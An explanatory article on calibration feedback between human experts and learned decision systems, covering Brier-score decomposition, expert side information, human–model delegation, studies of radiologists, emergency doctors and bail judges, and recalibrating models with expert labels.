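# Keeping human experts in the loop of learned decision systems through calibration feedback

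## Calibration, discrimination and the ways an expert can work with a model

A learned decision system is a model trained on data to make or inform decisions. Hospitals use these systems to flag sepsis and read scans, banks use them to spot fraud, and online platforms use them to find messages that need moderation. Specialists used to make many of these decisions alone. The systems usually attach a probability to each case, and calibration feedback is a loose name for methods that use this probability to keep specialists involved. Either the specialist's judgments help correct the model's confidence, or recorded outcomes and the model's output help correct the specialist's confidence.

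The expert is someone whose training or knowledge of the particular case would let them make the decision without the model. The expert sometimes disagrees with the model. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described one such case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The sepsis protocol calls for giving intravenous fluids quickly. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, judged that her kidneys could not cope with the extra fluid, and refused to give it. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid volume.

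The woman may well have had sepsis, so the doctor and the model did not necessarily disagree about the diagnosis. Her catheter made the standard treatment dangerous, and a perfectly accurate probability of sepsis would not have helped with that. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes a different objection, from Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento. She disputed the algorithm's estimate itself, because she was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong for failing to take her patient's leukemia into account.

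Suppose a doctor in Beebe's position sees a prediction of 80% but believes the probability is 40%. She can overrule the model for this patient. She can also give whoever maintains the model a label, her own probability or the missing fact about leukemia, so that the prediction is better for the next such patient. Or she may be wrong, and a record of her past judgments might show it. How she can help depends on what is wrong with the 80%.

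### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a model is calibrated, then of the cases to which it assigns 70%, about 70% turn out true, and the same goes for every other number it uses. With $p$ for the stated probability, and $y$ equal to 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one:

$$P(y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from those that do not. A common measure is the c statistic, or AUROC. It is the share of all possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which the ill patient has the higher probability, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. The c statistic depends only on how the probabilities rank the patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van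 Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cancer model. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 leaves the c statistic unchanged, but doctors who followed the new probabilities would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

A forecaster can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) borrow an example from Liberman and Tversky of a doctor who puts the chance of a boy at 50% before every birth. The doctor is calibrated, since about half of newborns are boys, but the forecasts don't distinguish boys from girls, so parents learn nothing about their own baby's sex.

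Calibration also depends on the choice of groups. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a calibrated predictor as one whose probability for each case equals the average frequency in that case's group, and considers different ways of choosing the groups. If everybody is in one group, the calibrated forecast is the base rate. If each combination of features has its own group, it is the best forecast possible from those features. Saying that a model is calibrated is therefore a fairly weak claim until somebody specifies the groups. One stronger requirement is multicalibration, which is calibration within each of many groups.

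### The Brier score and its parts

The usual way to score a set of forecasts with one number is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the correct probabilities.

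Suppose three models estimate the probability of illness for 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. Model A assigns 30% to everyone. Each ill patient contributes $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and each healthy one $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the average, which is the model's Brier score, is 0.21. Model B assigns 80% to 25 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and 13.3% to the other 75, of whom 10 are ill. Its score is 0.127. Model C divides the patients into the same two groups as B but assigns them 95% and 5%, and its score is 0.138.

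These totals do not show why A and C fall short of B. For that one needs to split the score, and *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard split, due to Murphy in 1973. Put the cases into groups $k$ that share a stated probability $p_k$. Write $n_k$ for the size of the group, $\bar y_k$ for the frequency of illness in it and $\bar y$ for the overall base rate. Then:

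$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y (1 - \bar y)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

Resolution measures discrimination and grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. For model B the resolution is $0.25 \times (0.8 - 0.3)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.133 - 0.3)^2 = 0.083$. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the patients, so no forecaster can change it.

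| Model | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | c statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% and 13.3% | 0 | 0.083 | 0.210 | 0.127 | 0.80 |
| C | 95% and 5% | 0.011 | 0.083 | 0.210 | 0.138 | 0.80 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless, because anyone who knows the base rate could make the same forecasts. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) adds that a constant forecast at the base rate is the only calibrated forecast with no discrimination. Model C discriminates as well as Model B, and only its confidence is miscalibrated.

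Recalibration is the adjustment of stated probabilities after the fact so that they match observed frequencies. For C this is easy. Somebody looks up what happened to the patients at 95% and at 5%, and changes the numbers to 80% and 13.3%. With more than two distinct numbers one fits a curve, and a common one is logistic recalibration, which Van Calster and colleagues also use. It works on the log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and for model C the fitted line is

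$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = -0.243 + 0.553\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

The slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too close to 0 and 1. Inputs of 95% and 5% produce B's two numbers.

Recalibration cannot turn A into B. It could only replace A's 30% with some other single number, which would make A worse. *Calibeating* (2022) states that, in general, the lowest Brier score any relabelling of the groups can reach is the refinement score, which is base-rate uncertainty minus resolution. This score is 0.127 for B and C and 0.21 for A. To get C below 0.127, somebody would need information that distinguishes patients within one of its groups, for instance by picking out some of the 10 ill people among the 75. Better tuning of the two numbers will not provide that information.

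So far, we have treated the frequencies as known. With 25 patients, the standard error on the 80% is about 8 percentage points, and when outcomes arrive late or never, there are no records from which to estimate the frequency. This is one reason to ask whether an expert's judgments could substitute for outcomes.

A calibration error of 0.011 may look too small to bother with. Whether it is depends on the decision. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery on ovarian tumors, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Suppose the doctor of the 100 patients also treats anyone at 10% or above. With C's numbers she treats 25 people. She spares 65 healthy patients a needless treatment and misses 10 ill ones, and if a miss is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the misses cost 90 units against 65 saved. She would have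 done better with model A, which puts everyone over the line, even though A has much the worse Brier score. Recalibrating C repairs the damage, since 13.3% is also over the line. (At this threshold B is no better than A either. Its sorting starts to pay for thresholds between 13.3% and 80%.)

The terminology in this area is inconsistent. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that the calibration part of the score has been called "validity", "reliability" and "calibration loss". "Discrimination" is more confusing because it has more than one definition as well as more than one name. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) defines it as the variance of the average forecast across the two outcomes, which grows with the gap between the average probability for ill patients and the average for healthy ones. That gap is 0.40 for model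 B and 0.54 for model C, so by this definition C discriminates better than B, but only because it is overconfident about the same groups. Resolution is more useful for judging what recalibration can and cannot repair, because it is equal for B and C.

### Two directions of calibration feedback

"Calibration feedback" also has more than one meaning. Psychologists who study judgment use it to mean feedback to a person. Stone and Opel distinguish performance feedback, which is information about how accurate a person's judgments are in general (for example, that she is overconfident), from environmental feedback, which is information about the task (for example, that high fever goes with pneumonia). Outcome feedback covers only whether one particular judgment was right. Calibration feedback in their sense is performance feedback about calibration. In the example, it suits a doctor who resembles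 model C, while a doctor who resembles model A needs to learn more about the disease.

The correction can come from a model instead of a record of outcomes. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show cancerous cells. They practiced with a model's probability shown after each judgment, then worked without it. The idea was that they might learn from the model which cells to be unsure about.

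Experts can also give feedback to the model, and the model in that same experiment was trained on such feedback. Skilled annotators had stated probabilities for images of this type, and researchers pooled and adjusted them to use as training labels. Expert feedback can be much cruder. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) studies an accounting platform on which a model proposes a category for each transaction, a bookkeeper confirms or corrects it, and the corrections go back into training. These corrections don't include probabilities. They can also change which cases the model tells apart, so only part of their effect is on calibration in the strict sense.

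Sinha and Pandey use "well-calibrated" more broadly, to describe a reviewer who overrides the model's mistakes and leaves its correct answers alone. This seems closer to discrimination, because a reviewer could do it perfectly without ever stating her confidence.

A number that works well in one direction, whether the expert is learning from the model or the model from the expert, may work badly in the other. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* argues this from an extreme case. A perfectly accurate model, once calibrated, outputs only 0% and 100%, so a learner who sees those numbers gets the right answers but no hint about which cases were hard. If both kinds of learning happen at once and nobody records outcomes, the expert drifts toward the model while the model trains on the expert, and their agreement eventually becomes weak evidence that either is right.

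### Advice, combination and delegation

Feedback of either sort leaves open who makes the decision. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the great majority of designs back to three basic arrangements.

In advice, also called assistance, the model gives its output to an expert, who decides. A radiologist who consults a computer's analysis of a scan works this way. The hospital in Henderson also says its AI supports its staff's judgment, but on the night in question a protocol had made the alert more like an order.

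In combination, a rule merges the expert's judgment and the model's into one. The simplest rule is an average, which turns a model's estimate of 80% and a doctor's estimate of 40% into 60%. More careful rules also account for how often each has been right.

In delegation, a rule assigns each case to either the model or the expert to decide alone. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, because they train the rule on data. Online moderation often works like this, with the model handling the plainly prohibited posts and people handling the ambiguous ones.

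*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts systems by how closely the human and the model interact. In one of its families, the two repeatedly correct each other's reasoning before they settle on a prediction. This family has no exact counterpart among the three arrangements and is probably the closest to two-way calibration feedback. The term "human in the loop" is also disputed. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) would reserve it for systems in which the AI makes the decision.

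These designs all aim for complementarity, meaning that a human and a model together do better than either alone. A model that improves a doctor's decisions does not achieve this if the model alone would have done better than the two together.

A small example shows how calibration affects this. Suppose a doctor makes the right call for 85% of patients, equally in both of model B's groups. Model B, which calls 25 patients ill and 75 healthy, is also right for 85 of the 100. A delegation rule gives each case to whichever party is more likely to be right, which is the best rule in the analysis of Nalisnick and colleagues. The model is 80% confident that the 25 are ill, so they go to the doctor. It is 86.7% confident that the 75 are healthy, so it keeps those cases. The expected number of right calls is $25 \times 0.85 + 65 = 86.25$, slightly more than the 85 that either achieves alone, so the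 team achieves complementarity. If model C replaces B, the team is back at 85. C sorts the patients exactly as B does, but it is overconfident, reporting 95% for every patient, so the rule sends none of them to the doctor.

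## What an expert can know that the model cannot

Suppose two patients have identical chest X-rays, and a doctor correctly says that one has a collapsed lung and the other does not. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses this thought experiment to explain how a doctor can improve a model. A model whose only input is the X-ray has to give both patients the same probability of a collapsed lung, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. The doctor must have used something not in the X-ray, such as a conversation with the patients or a physical examination. Information about a case that the expert has and the model's input lacks is called side information.

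An expert can have side information and still be less accurate than the model overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a toy example:

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \hat Y = \operatorname{sign}(X) + \operatorname{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is a factor in the model's input, $U$ is a factor that only the expert can observe, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. The model estimates $X$ precisely, while the expert's forecast $\hat Y$ reflects only whether each factor is above or below zero. For some natural distributions, the model beats the expert by a wide margin, even after a statistician rescales the expert's forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible. But the forecasts still contain the sign of $U$, which is missing from the model's input. Comparing their accuracy therefore cannot show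 whether the expert has anything to add.

### Indistinguishable sets

Real X-rays are almost never identical. Alur and colleagues loosen the condition and require only that no available model can separate the cases in any useful way. "Available" means belonging to a class of models $\mathcal F$ that somebody chooses in advance, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth or all networks with a certain architecture. A set of cases $S$ is indistinguishable if every model $f$ in the class satisfies

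$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

where $X$ is now the model's whole input and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The covariance is positive if the model's predictions tend to be higher for the ill patients in the set than for the healthy ones. When it is close to zero for every model, none of them can do much better within the set than to give everybody the set's average. Model B's 75 low-risk patients, of whom 10 were ill, would form such a set if no model in the class could help to find those 10.

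The method for using an expert then has three steps.

1. Divide past cases into indistinguishable sets. If the class contains only a few models, it is enough to group the cases on which all of them give nearly the same answers. For an infinite class, a boosting algorithm builds up one predictor until no model in the class can noticeably improve on it among cases with the same prediction, and those groups of cases are the sets.
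2. Within each set, fit a simple regression of the outcome on the expert's judgment, for example a straight line $\gamma + \beta \hat Y$.
3. For a new case, find its set, ask the expert for a judgment, and read the prediction off that set's line.

If the expert's judgment does not covary with the outcome in some set, the slope $\beta$ there is zero and the prediction is the set's average outcome. The expert's judgment therefore affects the prediction only where it has been informative in the past. An expert who is usually wrong in some set gets a negative slope, and their judgment is as useful there as that of an expert who is usually right. The method requires past cases with both an expert judgment and a known outcome.

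Alur and colleagues prove that in every set $k$, and for every model $f$ in the class,

$$\mathbb E_k\big[(Y - \gamma_k - \beta_k \hat Y)^2\big] + 4\operatorname{Cov}_k(Y, \hat Y)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb E_k\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] + 2\alpha$$

The expert-based prediction improves on the best model's squared error by at least four times the squared covariance of outcome and judgment, minus an approximation term of $2\alpha$. In an indistinguishable set, no model improves on predicting the set's average outcome by more than $2\alpha$. Regressing the outcome on the expert's judgment improves on that average by exactly $\operatorname{Cov}_k(Y, \hat Y)^2 / \operatorname{Var}_k(\hat Y)$. A judgment between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so this improvement is at least $4\operatorname{Cov}_k(Y, \hat Y)^2$.

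Suppose half the patients in a set are ill, and an expert's yes or no is right for 70% of the ill and 70% of the healthy. The best model can only forecast 50% for everyone, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The expert alone does worse, with a squared error of 0.30 when her answers are scored as forecasts of 100% and 0%. But the regression turns her yes into 70% and her no into 30%, and the error falls to $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Since 35% of the patients are ill and get a yes from her, the covariance is $0.35 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. The formula gives $4 \times 0.10^2 = 0.04$, which equals the drop from 0.25 to 0.21. The whole gain is in resolution, because the expert has split one group at 50% into two groups at 70% and 30%, which no recalibration of the model could have done.

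The formula is exact here only because she says yes half the time, which gives her answers the largest possible variance. When an expert rarely says yes, the true gain can be much larger than the guarantee. Suppose another expert says yes for 10% of the same patients and is always right when she does. The covariance between her answers and the outcome is 0.05, so the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.01, but the true gain is about 0.028.

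The theorem assumes that somebody has found the sets and knows the true average in each. With real data, both are estimates, and finding the sets can be hard for a rich class of models. The result extends beyond yes-or-no answers. It also applies to a doctor's written notes if somebody first converts them into a calibrated prediction.

### Three radiologists and eight X-ray models

Alur and colleagues tried the method on eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition for reading chest X-rays. The models were trained on 224,316 films. Eight radiologists read a further 500. The majority vote of five of them was treated as the correct answer, and the other three were compared with the models. The main task was to spot atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Over all 500 films, the radiologists and the models did about equally well on the Matthews correlation coefficient,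 which is the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and yes-or-no outcomes.

The researchers then grouped the films by the models' predictions. All eight models predicted yes for every film in one group of 148, or 29.6% of the total. A constant prediction has zero correlation with anything, and all three radiologists did better than that. The finding that human judgment can improve on the models for nearly 30% of patients is based on this result.

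The improvement is modest. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist recognized 18 of the 42 healthy patients but missed 17 of the ill ones, giving 107 right answers, compared with 106 for the models. The third radiologist also got 107 right, and the second got only 97. As final decisions, then, the radiologists' answers were at best slightly more accurate than diagnosing every patient with a collapsed lung.

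The radiologists' answers are more useful as an input to the regression. In this set, 79% of patients were ill when the first radiologist said yes, compared with 49% when she said no. The models can only assign every patient in the set the average of 72%. By these counts, her answers would lower the squared error in the set from 0.203 to 0.187. As with model B's two groups, the split affects only decisions with a threshold between the two figures, here 49% and 79%.

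Even this gain calls for caution, because other radiologists supplied the reference answers, so a habit that radiologists share would count as skill. The grouping also used the models' yes-or-no answers, and a model may well have assigned different probabilities to two films that it gave the same answer. The pattern was similar for pleural effusion and consolidation, but there were too few data to tell for the remaining two conditions.

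### An audit of emergency doctors

The thought experiment about identical X-rays is easier to carry out with simpler inputs. When patients have acute bleeding in the stomach or gut, emergency doctors must decide whether to admit them or send them home. Many use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points formula with nine inputs, including hemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and a doctor can ask whether the patient takes them, but the formula leaves this out.

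Alur and colleagues collected 3,617 such cases from three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned and was admitted in that time. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

| Decision rule | Admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes admitted | Others sent home |
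|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The formula is more accurate overall than the doctors at each of these cutoffs, although the doctors were evidently trying to avoid dangerous discharges rather than maximize accuracy. Based on these figures alone, a hospital might consider automating the decision.

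To test for expertise, the researchers pair patients who are identical on all nine inputs. For each pair, they flip a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions. They count the errors in the shuffled data and repeat this 1,000 times. If the doctors' decisions depended only on the nine inputs and luck, the real decisions should contain about as many errors as the shuffled ones. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with no more errors than the real decisions.

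In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The doctors therefore admitted the patient who turned out to need it in 42 of the 44 pairs where a swap mattered, which is very unlikely to be luck (p < 0.001). This also means that no model with only these nine inputs could reproduce everything the doctors knew.

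The decision to admit a patient may influence the outcome. Only an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure during that stay, so admission might itself produce some of the "bad outcomes" that seem to justify it. Alur and colleagues reply that a gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and that many wrongful discharges show up as readmissions. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a patient who would have had a procedure in the hospital but recovered at home still counts as correctly discharged.

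The test shows that the doctors had extra information but gives little indication of how useful it was. To measure that, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method of indistinguishable sets to the same patients. Exact matching had split 2,893 of them into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, too few to learn from. The paper instead used the class of regression trees with at most three levels of splits, which produced seven sets. On 724 held-back patients, the doctors' decisions still carried information within the sets. Adding those decisions lowered the squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

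Part of the reason may be that the regression received the doctors' judgments only as decisions to admit or not, which is a crude form. When a doctor admits 86% of patients, one more admission adds very little information. The same knowledge might have added more if the doctors had stated probabilities.

The seven sets can also help decide when to consult a doctor. Alur and colleagues compared policies that, for each set, admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to doctors. One policy consulted doctors for only one set and automated 86% of decisions. Among patients who did not need admission, it cut the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%, but it caught only 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the 99% that guidelines call for. Such a policy can identify groups of patients about whom doctors tend to know more than the model, but not the individual patients for whom this is true.

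### Side information or a better rule

An expert can add to a model in two ways, and improving the model affects each differently. She may have side information that the model doesn't receive, as the doctor does after asking about blood thinners. Or she may have the same input as the model but apply a decision rule that no model in the class implements, perhaps because the models are too simple to represent a pattern she notices or had too little data to learn it.

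If the expert's advantage over the model is side information, neither a larger model nor more cases with the same inputs will remove it. Somebody would have to record the missing fact. Recording whether a patient takes blood thinners might require one more field on a form, although Alur and colleagues note that the record may lack this information for patients who have had little contact with the health system. If the expert's advantage is instead a better rule for using the same inputs, more data or a larger model may be enough to match her.

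The radiologists' advantage was of the second kind, because they saw only the film, as the models did, and had no side information about the patient. The eight models date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones may well have learned whatever these radiologists noticed. But a radiologist in a hospital can also look at the patient's history, so Alur and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on what radiologists could contribute.

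The emergency doctors had side information beyond the nine numbers used as inputs, because they could distinguish between patients whose inputs were identical, which no rule based on those inputs can do. A model with access to the full medical record would have some of that information too.

Another experiment in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* shows that what counts as side information depends on the model's input. Volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The model received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. It was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best group of volunteers. Still, the volunteers' guesses were informative within every one of the model's indistinguishable sets. Whatever they noticed beyond the 33 features was side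 information for this model, but would not be for a network that takes the whole photograph as input.

To find out which kind of advantage an expert has, one can enlarge the class of models and repeat the analysis. If her judgments stop being informative within the new sets, her advantage was a better rule. Any advantage that remains as the class grows is increasingly likely to come from side information.

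### Judges who overrule a risk score

In the method above, a regression sets the weight given to the expert's judgment. When the expert makes the final decision, she has to set that weight herself, and she may put too much on what she knows. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how well bail judges do this in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm gave the judges risk scores for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges' legal task was to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new arrests before trial. They could overrule the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

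The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. To avoid confusing skill with leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges had similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and their records show roughly how such defendants behave when released. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for a range of risk scores.

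About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) did worse even than a rule that released the same share of defendants at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody. As a group, the judges therefore seem to have detained people who were slightly safer than average.

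Ten percent of the judges beat the algorithm. The researchers separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. If the judges had followed these predictions, defendants' misconduct rates would have been nearly the same for both groups. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than the predicted ones, and the weaker judges' decisions led to more, so the difference between the groups probably lies in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

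Some of the weaker judges' mistakes are visible in the data. They were more reluctant than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts risk well. They gave too little weight to pretrial officers' warnings, which are informative about risk. They set money bail more often, although the report they were given did not show what a defendant could afford. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

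The weaker judges may have been pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violent crime in particular or treating racial groups more equally. The researchers checked several such goals and got similar results. A more serious limit on applying the study to other experts is that these judges had little opportunity to learn about the defendant, far less than a doctor at the bedside has to learn about a patient. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions.

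The city's algorithm was also a simple points system. When the researchers replaced it with a stronger model that used the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%, a change well within the margin of error. Some of the judges' apparent advantage may have come from using a better rule, but this comparison can't show how much.

Pressing judges to follow algorithmic recommendations may not help much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct by defendants.

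A court might instead let only the better judges overrule the algorithm. Skill was fairly stable over time. A judge whose early cases suggested a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's was on average 0.69 points worse in later cases. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who the better ones are. Experience, gender, party and a law degree did not predict skill. Only a background in law enforcement did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

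## Using expert judgments to recalibrate the model

The bail judges decided every case themselves, but an expert can also change a model's decisions without making any of them, by supplying the standard that someone else uses to correct the model's confidence. Model C was easy to repair because there was a record of which patients had turned out to be ill. Often the outcomes aren't known yet, and some questions have no outcome that will settle them. For example, whether a chatbot's summary of a court case is good enough to use depends on what a competent lawyer thinks of it. In both situations, expert judgments have to be used in place of outcomes.

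Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, distinguish feedback on particular cases, such as a radiologist's labels for a set of scans, from feedback on the whole domain, such as which region of a scan matters. Developers can use either to change a model's training data, its training objective or its parameters. Recalibration is a smaller intervention that uses labels for particular cases to adjust the model's output without changing the model, so a few hundred labels can be enough.

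### Fitting a recalibration map

A recalibration map is a function that turns each probability the model states into a new one. To fit it, somebody collects cases that have both a stated probability and an expert's label, and looks for the map whose new probabilities best match the labels. A common choice is the linear-in-log-odds transformation, or LLO, which has the same form as the line fitted to model C:

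$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \alpha\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) + \beta$$

It is easier to work with in odds, where the odds of $p$ are $p/(1-p)$:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = e^{\beta} \times \text{odds}_{\text{old}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a blood cell is cancerous. It gives 100 cells a probability of 50%, and pathologists find that 80 of them are cancerous. It gives another 90 cells a probability of 20%, and the pathologists find that 30 of them are cancerous. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so $e^\beta$ must equal the odds for 80%, which are 4. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1/4, while the pathologists' labels give odds of 30 to 60, or 1/2. So $1/2 = 4 \times (1/4)^\alpha$, which gives $\alpha = 1.5$.

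The map now applies to cells that no pathologist has looked at. A cell with a predicted probability of 30% has odds of 0.43. The map changes these odds to $4 \times 0.43^{1.5} \approx 1.12$, a probability of 53%. If the laboratory flags everything above 50%, it will now flag this cell.

With more than two stated probabilities, usually no LLO map fits exactly, so one picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the experts' labels most probable. In the terms of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, an $\alpha$ below 1, like model C's, indicates over-extremity, and a positive $\beta$ indicates under-prediction.

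Temperature scaling is the same map with $\beta$ fixed at zero. It can move probabilities toward or away from 50%, but it leaves 50% unchanged. In the example, it would leave the first 100 cells at 50%, although 80 of them are cancerous. Isotonic regression uses no formula. It orders the labeled cases by stated probability and merges neighboring groups wherever the higher-rated group has a smaller share of positives. The resulting step function can fit almost any non-decreasing curve, but each step may depend on only a few cases, so isotonic regression needs more labels than LLO.

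None of these maps reverses the model's ranking of two cases, so they cannot supply discrimination that the model lacks. Labels can do more when there are several models to combine. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studied panels of models that pick the better of two answers, using half of each benchmark's correct answers to weight the judges and recalibrate the result. On all four benchmarks, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top five judges, although the usual advice is to keep only the most accurate. On one benchmark with 174 judges, the log loss, which penalizes giving the correct answer a low probability, was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. As with experts who are usually wrong, even a judge that is right only 30% of the time can help once the labels show that its votes need reversing.

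### Labeling blood cells on DiagnosUs

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tried recalibration on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. Companies use such labels to train models. The labelers don't have to be pathologists. The reliable judgments are the correct answers the platform already has for its gold-standard images.

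Those answers can come from experts. *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, treated agreement among three pathologists as the truth. The three had agreed on 633 of 840 images. The study excluded the other 207, which were presumably harder.

In the field experiment, 290 people judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. A third of the images each person saw were gold-standard ones, with feedback after each answer. The other two thirds came without feedback, and 20% of these were cancerous. The researchers knew the answers to these too, but used them only for scoring. They varied the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images (20% or 50%) and how people answered (yes or no, or a probability on a slider), which made four groups of 67 to 75 people.

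The reason for varying the feedback is the prevalence effect. When positives are rare, people say no more often, so they miss more positives and raise fewer false alarms. Experts are also susceptible. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe found that experts were reluctant to say yes from the start of the experiment, perhaps because cancerous cells are rare in their daily work.

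For each image, the researchers averaged nine randomly chosen answers into a crowd label. They tried LLO at two stages, first recalibrating each person's probabilities with that person's feedback images, then recalibrating the crowd's averages with the crowd's labels for the feedback images. The error rates with 20% feedback were roughly as follows.

| Type of answer | Individual misses | Individual false alarms | Crowd misses | Crowd false alarms |
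|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | below 3% |
| Probabilities | 35–40% | 10–15% | well below 28% | below 3% |
| Probabilities, individuals recalibrated | 60% | 3% | 55% | below 3% |
| Probabilities, individuals and crowd recalibrated | – | – | 9% | 3% |

Balanced feedback, with 50% cancerous cells, lowered misses and raised false alarms for every type of answer, which brought the two error rates much closer together. So a platform can shift people's errors on unlabeled images just by changing the mix of images it gives feedback on.

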